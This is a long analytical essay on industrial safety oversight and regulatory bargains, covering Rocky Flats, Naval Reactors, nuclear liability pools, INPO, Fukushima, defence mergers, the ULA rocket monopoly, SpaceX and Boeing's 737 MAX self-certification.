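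On Mother's Day 1969, oily rags flecked with plutonium caught fire in a building that held 7,641 pounds of it. *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*, an encyclopedia article, credits firefighters and luck with keeping the roof from burning through. Edward Giller, a senior commission official, told Congress the next year that the fire had come close to contaminating hundreds of square miles. Independent scientists with no official role and no access to the plant then tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium, which forced the commission to acknowledge the earlier leaks.

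### Why inspections changed so little

GAO, Congress's auditor, urged more independent safety checks at DOE's nuclear sites in *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, published in 1981. By 1986 a safety staff at DOE headquarters was sending teams to Rocky Flats. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) describes what they found in three inspections:

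- Workers handled contaminated objects without surgical gloves and did not always check themselves for radiation.
- Different buildings calibrated their radiation monitors in different ways.
- Many of the people who oversaw safety were also responsible for production.

The teams listed 230 concerns and recommendations, often repeating what an earlier team had said. DOE's safety staff took the repetition as a sign that Rockwell was not committed to fixing the problems. By October 1988 Rockwell considered 67 items closed, but DOE had not closed any. On 29 September, DOE's resident safety inspector and two employees walked into a contaminated area without respirators, apparently because waste drums and a toolbox hid the warning sign. DOE ordered the building to shut down about a week later.

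The inspectors could see the faults, but other officials set Rockwell's performance fees. GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats* (1989) found that the company received $26.8 million in these fees for fiscal years 1986 to 1988, about 84 percent of the maximum. The officials who set the fees played down safety problems and gave more weight to production, and headquarters did not review their evaluations. Rockwell therefore had more to gain from meeting production targets than from correcting the faults on the list.

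DOE also protected its contractors from fines. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1989) compared DOE with the Department of Defense, whose contractors were subject to the same waste law. The Pentagon generally made contractors pay the costs of their own violations, unless they had asked for its help in complying and not received it. DOE thought it was responsible for shielding its contractors. The contrast suggests that DOE chose to be generous, since the Pentagon also had secret work and urgent orders.

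### The raid, the plea and the safety board

On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats and seized its records. DOE suspended plutonium production later that year and never resumed it. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours and paid $18.5 million. Part of the case concerned blocks that Rockwell had made by mixing sludge from waste ponds with cement. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the blocks sat in a parking lot for three years, and rain and snowmelt washed the crumbling material into the soil.

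The fine was one of the largest ever for pollution, but it was less than Rockwell's performance fees for the three years to 1988. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reported a House subcommittee's complaint that the Justice Department had settled too quickly and placed little value on environmental crimes. The grand jurors had wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from DOE. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea for nine months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

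In its own report, Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused Rockwell of controlling DOE by controlling what it knew about conditions at the plant, and accused DOE of keeping independent authorities from inspecting the plant. Grand juries hear mainly the prosecution's evidence, so these accusations are untested. In *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, a lawyer who had worked on the case also disputed the congressional criticism. But the claim about information fits the earlier record of leaks that outsiders discovered or learned about years late.

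Neighbours sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 over contamination of their land. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, and DOE paid under its indemnity. Neither company ever owned the plant, so an accident could not destroy their property either.

In September 1988, before the raid, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to check DOE's weapons sites. Its members do not work for DOE, and they publish their recommendations. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject each one, which makes it harder for DOE to ignore a warning quietly. The board cannot fine anybody or close a plant. It soon pressed DOE about the operators' readiness to restart Rocky Flats and about plutonium that had collected in the ventilation ducts. Production never resumed there, so we can't tell from Rocky Flats whether the board would have made an operating plant safer.

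### How the Navy checks its reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and DOE, has also worked in secret and regulated itself. Hyman Rickover, a captain and later an admiral, ran it for 34 years. By December 2024 it was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

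Around the time it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA studied the office's methods and recorded that the programme had never had a reactor accident (NASA, 2003). About 300 engineers worked at the office's headquarters. According to a budget review published by the White House, this government staff makes all the major technical decisions, including on design and procurement. Rockwell's customer relied much more on the company to tell it what was happening.

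The office stations its own staff where the work is done. In 2003 it had about 70 at each of its two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. They made unannounced checks on all three daily shifts and could stop an unsafe operation immediately. Whoever wrote a technical requirement was expected to join the audits of it to see whether people followed it. Each site also had to assess itself, and the auditors marked it down for any problem it had missed, so a manager who hid a fault risked a second bad mark in addition to the one for the fault itself.

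Senior managers learned of small faults quickly. The heads of the laboratories and field offices wrote to the director every two weeks. Serious incidents had to be reported directly to the director, and managers formally reviewed near misses. Engineers sorted causes into procedures, materials, people and design, and kept each case open until someone had shown that the repair worked. Every technical section concerned had to agree to important decisions.

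Naval Reactors depended on only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which sold it much of what they made. It had less choice of supplier than a normal buyer, but it knew the work well enough to judge it. It paid its main contractors their costs and a fixed fee, with no bonus for output. AT&T took no fee at all at Sandia, while Rockwell earned more when officials liked its production figures.

### How good the naval record is

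The absence of a naval reactor accident is weaker evidence than it seems. American nuclear power stations have had one large core meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, naval reactors would be expected to have about 1.5 such meltdowns in their 7,600 reactor-years, with about a one in five chance of having none. Naval reactors are also smaller than those in power stations and spend much of their time at low power.

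Outside audits are better evidence. In 1989 a House subcommittee asked GAO to investigate complaints about the Navy's laboratories and training reactors. GAO's auditors wrote to more than 4,000 people who worked at or for Knolls, the laboratory where the complaints had begun, and invited them to report problems after hours. They also took 57 air samples for asbestos and reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports. GAO (1991) found no accident that damaged reactor fuel, and no worker over the federal radiation limit in records going back to 1967. Naval Reactors' field offices had performed 919 safety and environmental audits in three years, and in GAO's sample, managers tracked the faults until they were fixed.

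GAO also found minor incidents, contamination from past waste disposal and some wrongly classified documents. It noted that the programme had historically been exempt from most outside oversight. The board that Congress created in 1988 has no authority over it. Most published figures therefore come from the programme itself. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a rate of 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 working hours in 2025, against 2.6 for American industry in 2024. This is weak evidence of better safety practice, because many of the programme's workers are engineers and scientists.

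The Navy has had its own failures. The nuclear submarines Thresher and Scorpion sank in 1963 and 1968 with 228 people aboard. The Navy did not trace either loss to a reactor accident, but Thresher's reactor probably shut down when the crew needed power to surface. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover, by then retired, for taking gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, a submarine builder he had supervised. In 2007 sailors on the submarine Hampton skipped chemical tests of the reactor's cooling water and forged the records. An inspection exposed this within weeks, and the Navy dismissed the captain.

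General Electric worked for both customers, which allows a rough comparison. It ran Knolls for Rickover, and from 1946 to the mid-1960s it ran Hanford for the Atomic Energy Commission. At Hanford in December 1949, it deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment, which the public learned about in 1986. Gosling and Fehner's *The Department of Energy and Environmental Management* describes waste as a low priority for the commission in its early years. GAO inspected Knolls four decades later, when standards were higher, so the difference between the sites is only suggestive. But because General Electric ran both, the company's character alone cannot explain that difference.

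### What Price-Anderson pays

The American nuclear power industry needed protection from liability to get started. In 1957 insurers would cover no more than $60 million of damage from a reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of government indemnity and capped the operator's liability at the combined $560 million. Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's share with a pool financed by the industry, a design that some proposals for AI liability copy.

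The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for 2025:

- Private insurance covers the first $500 million of damage to the public from an accident at any one site.
- If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This makes 95 × $158 million, or about $15 billion.
- If that is still not enough, a court can add up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor. This makes another $750 million.

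The American pool totals about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that, the owners owe nothing more, though Congress has promised to consider further relief. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. That estimate includes work on the site, which the American pool would not cover, but compensation alone has far exceeded $16 billion.

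Suppose an accident causes $2 billion of damage. Insurers pay $500 million, and reactor operators split the remaining $1.5 billion, paying about $15.8 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as a careful company in another state. Liability therefore gives each operator little reason to take care but a reason to monitor the others.

A power company has more to lose than a weapons contractor, because it owns the reactor. The accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in payments for claims and litigation, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost roughly $1 billion. The NRC now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for such cleanups. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry mutual, provides it.

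### Inspection by competitors

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. According to NASA, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and another 100 went off when it began. Naval reactors, by contrast, only have alarms that require a response. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

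The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to share such lessons and inspect its members. Every American company with a nuclear power station joined. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. INPO also hired many people Rickover had trained.

Teams from INPO, including staff from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work for a week or two and then grade the plant. INPO tells the chief executives of all the companies how each plant did, and the property insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Poor performers have to explain themselves to people who know enough to judge their excuses and whose companies might have to help pay for an accident.

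Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the executives' belief that another meltdown anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Rees argued that peer pressure had made plants safer, but that it worked because the NRC backed it with the power to close a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports both parts of the argument, because INPO identified the problem early but the company's directors heeded it only after the government ordered the plant to close. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the company's president and chief executive both left within months.

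Reactors across the industry became more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s, while output rose from under 60 percent of capacity to around 90 percent. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners closed some of the worst plants. INPO covered every American reactor, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect.

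Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) tests whether competition makes reactor operators cut corners on safety. Around 2000, nearly half of American reactors passed from regulated monopolies to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate at these reactors and improved on some measures. Such a company loses sales during an unplanned shutdown, so profit gives it some reason to operate safely. The result covers frequent, minor events and is weaker evidence about rare disasters.

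In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO had not found the hole. The NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the reactor run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced that decision.

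INPO is also weak on accountability. It keeps plant reports confidential so that staff will speak openly. A public interest group sued to get the copies INPO had given the NRC, and in 1992 an appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The public learns about a badly run plant mainly when the NRC acts.

### Japan's falsified inspections

Japan called its system "national policy, private management". The government decided that the country needed nuclear power, and private regional monopolies built and ran most of the plants, charging regulated prices that covered their costs. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inspected the plants. It belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

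A 1961 law made Japanese nuclear operators liable without limit for accident damage, required them to insure part of it and let the state help with the rest. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government financed compensation through a new public body, and in 2012 it took control of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to keep it solvent. Unlimited liability had not made TEPCO careful, perhaps because its managers thought a disaster too unlikely to plan for or expected the state to rescue Tokyo's electricity supplier.

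In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed damage at one of its Fukushima reactors. Officials revealed his identity to TEPCO and left much of the investigation to the company. The government did not announce until August 2002 that it suspected 29 falsifications in TEPCO's inspection records, many concerning cracks in the steel shrouds around reactor cores. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

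TEPCO's forgery resembles the one on the Hampton. An inspector found the Navy's false records within weeks, but TEPCO's went back to the 1980s and came to light because a foreign contractor's employee wrote a letter. The agency's treatment of Sugaoka also gave other witnesses a good reason to keep quiet.

### Fukushima and regulatory capture

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. A tsunami about 15 metres high then flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave of 15.7 metres was possible at the site. Its managers asked for more research and did not build defences in the meantime.

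A commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said that both TEPCO and the nuclear safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulators had let the industry decide whether and when to act on such warnings.

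The strongest evidence dates from the early 1990s, when officials considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. The commission found that the officials asked the power companies to draft the reasons why this was unnecessary. Such a record of contact between regulator and industry is rare, and the decision plainly saved the companies money. The case comes close to meeting Moss and Carpenter's standard for capture, although the officials may have sincerely believed that Japan's grid was too reliable to fail for long.

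The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a ten-year review by a private group, repeats the parliamentary commission's complaint that TEPCO worked closely with its regulators, influenced them and avoided responsibility. It also describes a problem that can exist without improper influence, which it calls "homework style" regulation. The regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. TEPCO could therefore pass every test and still have its generators in a basement that would flood. The review contrasts this approach with American rules that set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leave the method to the operator.

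Four major inquiries examined the disaster, and *Lessons From Fukushima* notes that each sponsor expected the others to be biased. The parliamentary commission's most disputed claim was in the preface to its English edition, where Kurokawa called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed cultural habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected in the Financial Times that if culture is to blame, nobody is responsible.

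The Onagawa plant is the best argument against the cultural explanation, because its owner, Tohoku Electric, was also a Japanese regional monopoly and had the same regulator as TEPCO, yet its reactors shut down safely. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high. Tohoku had built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level, largely because one of its executives, Yanosuke Hirai, had insisted on high ground. The regulator required neither company to build that high, so much depended on individuals like Hirai.

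### Plant age, urgency and simpler missions

The Navy's laboratories also had secrecy, indemnity and self-regulation, so these cannot by themselves explain the poor record at Rocky Flats. The bigger difference was in the government customer. Naval Reactors had enough engineers to judge a contractor's work, could stop that work, and paid no bonus for output. Poor work would also have endangered the Navy's own submarine crews, who sleep a short distance from the reactor. DOE had capable inspectors at Rocky Flats by 1986, but the officials who rewarded the contractor wanted plutonium parts.

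Age is a plausible alternative explanation, because much of Rocky Flats dated from the 1950s and had old wiring and alarms. But the plant was five years old when the 1957 fire broke out. A plutonium building that opened in 1981 had major problems from the start, GAO reported, and by 1988 it was not operating because of poor design, so work continued in older buildings, where workers faced more radiation. Meanwhile, American power reactors became more reliable as they aged.

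Urgency did harm at Hanford, where the government wanted plutonium before it knew how to dispose of the waste. It explains less about the 1980s, when the United States was not fighting a major war and already had thousands of warheads. The Navy was also racing the Soviet Union, and its reactor programme had a power reactor running within seven years of starting, according to Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)*, a paper by a safety board engineer who had worked for the programme. Urgency seems to do the most damage when the people who feel it also decide whether the work is safe enough.

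The strongest rival explanation is that the Navy's mission is simpler. The Navy uses a small family of similar reactors, selects and trains its own crews, and changes designs slowly. Rocky Flats cut, melted and chemically recovered plutonium, which can catch fire in air, using dozens of processes across more than 100 buildings. Rocky Flats would probably have had more accidents than the Navy under any supervisor. But a harder mission does not explain why successive inspections found the same faults, or why workers went without gloves and a toolbox stood in front of a warning sign.

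## American defence mergers, the rocket launch monopoly and Boeing since 1993

Competition law played little part in the nuclear bargains. In other industries, American officials have often had to choose between enforcing it and sparing a firm that the armed forces or diplomats wanted to protect. O'Keefe, who then worked on policy at OpenAI and was affiliated with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed such cases in 2020. The survey covers every American antitrust case O'Keefe could find in which earlier writers had discussed in some detail how national security affected the outcome.

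Some of the eleven entries are single lawsuits, and others are whole waves of mergers. In four, security and economic goals did not really conflict. For example, breaking up German cartels in rubber and military optics served both. In the other seven, officials had to put one ahead of the other.

| Case, with O'Keefe's date | What happened | President involved | Which prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
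| Union Pacific, 1943 | Officials blocked a price-fixing indictment during the wartime moratorium | Yes | Security |
| Oil cartel, 1952 | Criminal case became a civil one, which ended in settlements | Yes | Security, mostly |
| United Fruit, 1953 | Suit over a banana monopoly was delayed, then settled mildly | Yes | Security, mostly |
| Uranium cartel, 1972 | Gulf Oil paid a $40,000 fine; its foreign partners faced no charges | No evidence | Security, probably |
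| AT&T, 1974 | The company was broken up despite Weinberger's plea | Yes | Economics |
| Transatlantic airlines, 1984 | Reagan stopped a grand jury investigation that had angered Britain | Yes | Security |
| Merger review, 2015 | The Pentagon withdrew a proposal for its own power to block mergers | No evidence | Economics |

Security prevailed over economics in all four conflicts from 1940 to 1972, but economics prevailed in two of the three later ones. O'Keefe suggests that this reflects the rise of the Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers who thought antitrust should aim only for efficient markets, but warns that the sample is small. With only seven cases, both wins for economics would fall among the last three one time in seven if the order were random.

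The 2015 case also differs from the rest because the Pentagon wanted stricter control of mergers than the antitrust agencies were providing, so putting economics ahead of security meant more leniency for defence firms. AT&T is therefore the only case in the table where antitrust officials clearly overcame a plea to spare a company. Cases that officials decided not to open would also have left little trace, so the table probably understates the influence of security.

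A firm might fear the opposite, that the government will use antitrust law to punish it for something unrelated. O'Keefe found only one case that comes close. The Justice Department was ready to sue United Fruit when Guatemala began seizing the company's land, and diplomats had the suit postponed. After an American-backed coup removed Guatemala's government in 1954, the State Department dropped its objection to the suit for a time, partly to show that the American government was not acting on the company's behalf.

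### Security arguments since the survey

When O'Keefe finished the survey, the Qualcomm case was still on appeal. In 2019 a district court had ordered the company to change how it licensed patents and sold chips. The Justice Department sided with Qualcomm against the FTC, and the appeals court cited the warnings from the Departments of Defense and Energy when it suspended part of the order during the appeal. The security argument therefore helped Qualcomm delay some of the changes, but the court did not rely on it when it later ruled for the company. That ruling was unanimous, according to Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Sweeping Injunction Against Qualcomm* (2020).

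Security had more effect on the merger of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper Networks, the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop the $14 billion deal. Its antitrust lawyers told HPE that selling Instant On, a smaller networking business, would not be an adequate remedy. On 25 June the department's leadership took over the negotiations. Two days later the department settled the case in return for the sale of Instant On and a licence of some Juniper software to competitors, according to Daily Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval* (2026).

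The department dismissed two senior antitrust officials in July. Two days later Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that intelligence agencies had persuaded the Attorney General to allow the merger because it would help American firms compete with Huawei. A source told Fortune (2025) that people in the government saw the combined company as a "bulwark" against Huawei in foreign markets. Both accounts came mostly from unnamed officials defending a decision that was already under attack. One of the dismissed officials, Roger Alford, said that two colleagues had "perverted justice" to settle the case.

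Thirteen states challenged the settlement in court. Judge Casey Pitts remarked that the sales were so insignificant that they might have been meant to "create the appearance" of a remedy (Cooney, 2026, *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*). Pitts also found that HPE had failed to disclose a lobbyist's meetings with officials from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. But the judge approved the settlement in August 2026, partly because the government could otherwise have dropped the case and obtained nothing. The intelligence agencies may well have been worried about Huawei. But HPE's lobbyist was talking to them and their assessment isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether that worry led to the settlement or was only used to justify it.

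If we include HPE and a 2006 rocket launch monopoly that the survey omits, security has prevailed over economics in three of the five conflicts from AT&T onwards. Little remains of the trend towards economics, which O'Keefe had said might reverse if security regained the importance it had in the mid-twentieth century.

Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division until she resigned in February 2026, opposed the HPE settlement and lost, according to sources quoted in The Capitol Forum's *HPE/Juniper*. In a September 2025 speech, *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Keynote Address*, she said that "national champions are too often national chokepoints". Her example was AT&T, which had argued that breaking it up would endanger the country in the Cold War. Slater pointed to how the Cold War ended, though that proves little about the effects of the breakup. But "chokepoint" is a fair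 description of a supplier that a government cannot replace, and the defence industry has many such suppliers.

### The Pentagon dinner and the defence mergers

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 defence executives to dinner. Perry showed them a chart indicating that the industry had more companies than the shrinking budget could support, and encouraged them to merge. The Pentagon would reimburse some restructuring costs but would not choose the mergers. Norman Augustine, then head of Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper.

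The largest mergers of the following years joined Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft, and Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, found that the five largest contractors' share of military contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000.

To find out how this affected purchasing, the two economists divided the Pentagon's contracts from 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets, such as aircraft components or engineering services. A merger changes a market far more when both firms sell in it than when only one does, so they compared markets where the merging firms had overlapped heavily with markets where they had not.

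Competition fell in markets where the merging firms had overlapped. The study implies that if two companies with 10 percent of a market each merged, the share of money the Pentagon awards without competition, or after a single bid, would rise by 7 percentage points. The share spent through cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a firm's costs and add a profit, would rise by 5 points. The economists did not find the same pattern when they repeated the analysis for Lockheed Martin's attempt to buy Northrop Grumman, which the government stopped. This makes it less likely that the affected markets would have changed without the mergers.

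Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers raised costs. Spending fell in the markets the mergers affected most. In a separate comparison of 194 large weapons programmes, the cost of those run by merged firms rose only 1 or 2 percent relative to the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The economists' explanation is that the Pentagon is often the only customer and will be buying again next year, so a contractor has reason not to exploit it too far.

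The evidence on cost is weaker than the evidence on competition. The margin of error in the weapons comparison is wide enough that costs could have risen by a tenth. The data also end in 2001 and do not measure late deliveries or the quality of the weapons. The finding does not contradict the TransDigm audits, because the Pentagon has analysts watching every large missile programme and collects cost data on it, while TransDigm sold spare parts in orders small enough to be exempt from supplying such data.

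By 2022 the Pentagon considered consolidation a danger. OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022) summarises its assessment. The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence, meaning firms that sell whole systems directly to the government, had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, and three sources supplied 90 percent of missiles. The fall to five overstates the consolidation, since the five largest firms had less than a third of contract spending in 2000. The missile figure is more worrying. As the United States tried to replace weapons sent to Ukraine, a Pentagon official, Halimah Najieb-Locke, said that having fewer contractors limited everybody's ability to raise production (Thropp (2023)).

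Mullins (2025), a former adviser to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, argues in *The Myths of the Last Supper* that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. Mullins points out that military spending had fallen by 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush, and that Clinton's first budget cut it by almost 8 percent more. A Bush official had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. Foreign competition had also been driving out suppliers for years. According to one estimate, the number of companies in key defence sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, when military spending was high.

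The research Mullins cites supports part of this. One study found that defence mergers followed the general rise in mergers across the economy more closely than they followed military budgets. That suggests the dinner was less important, but it also weakens the claim that falling budgets left no alternative, because budgets should then have been the better predictor. The government could still block individual deals. Northrop Grumman remains independent because the Justice Department sued in 1998 to keep Lockheed Martin from buying it. Lockheed Martin cancelled its purchase of the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022, after the FTC sued.

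Mullins is more persuasive about spare capacity, which disappeared largely because the Pentagon's contracts did not pay for it. The Pentagon helped to pay for the mergers but did not require the merged firms to keep spare capacity in return.

### Why the Pentagon backed a rocket monopoly

For rockets, the Pentagon did pay for spare capacity. In the late 1990s the Air Force gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each towards two new rockets, the Delta IV and the Atlas V. It expected commercial satellite companies to buy many of the flights, which would keep the price down. That market collapsed, leaving two production lines to share a few government launches a year. In 2005 the companies proposed to put both rockets into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), and said this would save the government $100 million to $150 million a year.

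The Pentagon cared more about having two rockets than about having two companies. Three Titan IV launches in a row had failed in 1998 and 1999, at a cost of around $3 billion. If one type of rocket was grounded after a failure, the Pentagon wanted another that could launch spy satellites. It feared that Boeing would abandon the Delta IV, which had lost the company a lot of money.

The FTC thought the joint venture would create a monopoly and probably raise prices. In August 2006 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Kenneth Krieg, told the agency that the benefits to national security outweighed the loss of competition. The FTC gave way in October and attached conditions in a consent order:

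- ULA had to treat all makers of government satellites equally, including competitors of its two owners.
- When Boeing or Lockheed Martin sold the government a satellite together with its launch, they had to consider other companies' rockets on equal terms.
- The companies had to keep competitors' confidential information away from staff who could exploit it.
- A compliance officer chosen by the Pentagon would check that they obeyed.

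These terms protected satellite makers fairly well but did not limit what ULA could charge. The government also paid ULA around $1 billion a year, separately from the price of each rocket, to keep launch pads and crews ready. The bargain had a clear protection, a clear obligation and a monitor for part of it, but no date for reopening the market.

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, sued in 2005 to stop the joint venture. A federal judge dismissed the suit because SpaceX did not yet have a rocket that could compete.

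### Reliability, cost and a Russian engine

ULA kept its main promise, launching more than 150 times without losing a payload. A leaking valve left two spy satellites in too low an orbit in 2007, but their owner counted the mission as a success. A rocket with a 2 percent chance of failure per launch would complete 150 launches without one only about one time in twenty, so ULA's record is unlikely to be luck. But the record does not show that reliability needed a monopoly. SpaceX was competing for customers, and its Falcon 9 destroyed two payloads in 2015 and 2016, then flew more than 300 times before its next failure.

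The government had much less control over cost. GAO reported in 2011 that the Pentagon was preparing to commit to years of rocket purchases without knowing enough to negotiate a fair price. It lacked data on subcontractors' costs, and in 2007 officials had waived some requirements for cost data in exchange for lower prices. The Pentagon had also relied on the contractors' own analysis of how many rockets it needed to buy to keep the industry healthy.

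In 2012 the Pentagon raised its estimate for the whole launch programme from about $35 billion for 91 launches to about $70 billion for 151, or from roughly $385 million to $465 million per launch. Some of the increase was inflation, since the programme now ran ten years longer, but Boeing and Lockheed Martin had promised savings.

Having two rockets also gave less security than the Pentagon had expected. The Atlas V used a Russian engine, the RD-180, which American officials had accepted in the 1990s partly to keep Russian engineers from working for hostile states. They had planned to make the engine in the United States as well, but dropped the plan to save money. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, a Russian deputy prime minister threatened to stop supplying engines for military launches. Congress restricted purchases of the engine, then relaxed the limits because ULA's only immediate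 alternative was the much more expensive Delta IV. ULA's replacement for both rockets, the Vulcan, did not fly until January 2024.

### How SpaceX got in

The Pentagon's bargain had made no provision for a competitor, but NASA created one. It began funding SpaceX in 2006 to develop a cargo service for the International Space Station, and in 2008 gave it a $1.6 billion delivery contract. This let SpaceX prove the Falcon 9 without a military customer. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over its plan to buy dozens of rocket stages from ULA without competition. They settled, and the Air Force certified the Falcon 9 for military satellites in May 2015.

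ULA did not bid for the first launch the Air Force opened to competition, so SpaceX won it in 2016 for $82.7 million. The Air Force said this was about 40 percent less than it had expected to pay from past experience. The saving is real, but comparing that price directly with the programme average of $465 million would overstate it, because the average included heavier rockets and the cost of keeping ULA ready to launch. ULA responded by cutting staff and advertising its basic Atlas V for $109 million.

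As in the aluminium industry after 1945, public money had built up a competitor before officials had to decide whether they could do without the monopolist. But Alcoa's competitors stayed comparable to it in size, while SpaceX has far outgrown ULA. In 2025 the Falcon 9 flew about 165 times and ULA's rockets flew six. That April the Space Force assigned 28 of its 54 most demanding launches for the next few years to SpaceX, 19 to ULA and 7 to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's company. It had already moved several navigation satellites to SpaceX because of delays to ULA's Vulcan rocket.

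The American government depends on SpaceX for more than launches. The company builds satellites for American intelligence agencies and provides communications to the armed forces through Starlink. Boeing's Starliner had to return from its first crewed flight in 2024 without its crew, which left SpaceX's Dragon capsule as the only American vehicle regularly carrying astronauts to the space station.

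In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk said that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon capsule. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. Each man would have greatly harmed his own side by carrying out his threat, which probably helped to end the quarrel, but SpaceX had no written obligation to keep the capsule flying.

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. A government that wants to discipline xAI therefore has to deal with the firm that launches its spy satellites. An incomplete consent order at least bound ULA's owners. SpaceX won most of its position through competition, so no comparable order sets out its obligations in return.

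### Boeing checks its own aircraft

Boeing, which owns half of ULA, became the only American maker of large airliners when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The FTC allowed the merger without conditions because it judged that McDonnell Douglas no longer sold enough airliners to be a real competitor. The commissioners denied that they were creating a national champion and said that only Congress could permit a harmful merger for the sake of American trade. The Clinton administration, however, threatened retaliation when the European Commission considered forbidding the merger. Boeing won European approval by giving up exclusive contracts with three American airlines.

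The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe. It has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, because it cannot employ an expert on every component. The FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work until 2009, when Boeing began selecting and supervising them itself. Eventually about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first let Boeing approve 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and that by late 2016 this had risen to 79 of 91.

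Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had introduced a more efficient version of its A320 and American Airlines was about to order it in large numbers. Designing a new aircraft would have taken years longer, so Boeing put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

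Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required Southwest's pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, out of the pilots' manual. It had meanwhile made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA officials responsible for training did not know this.

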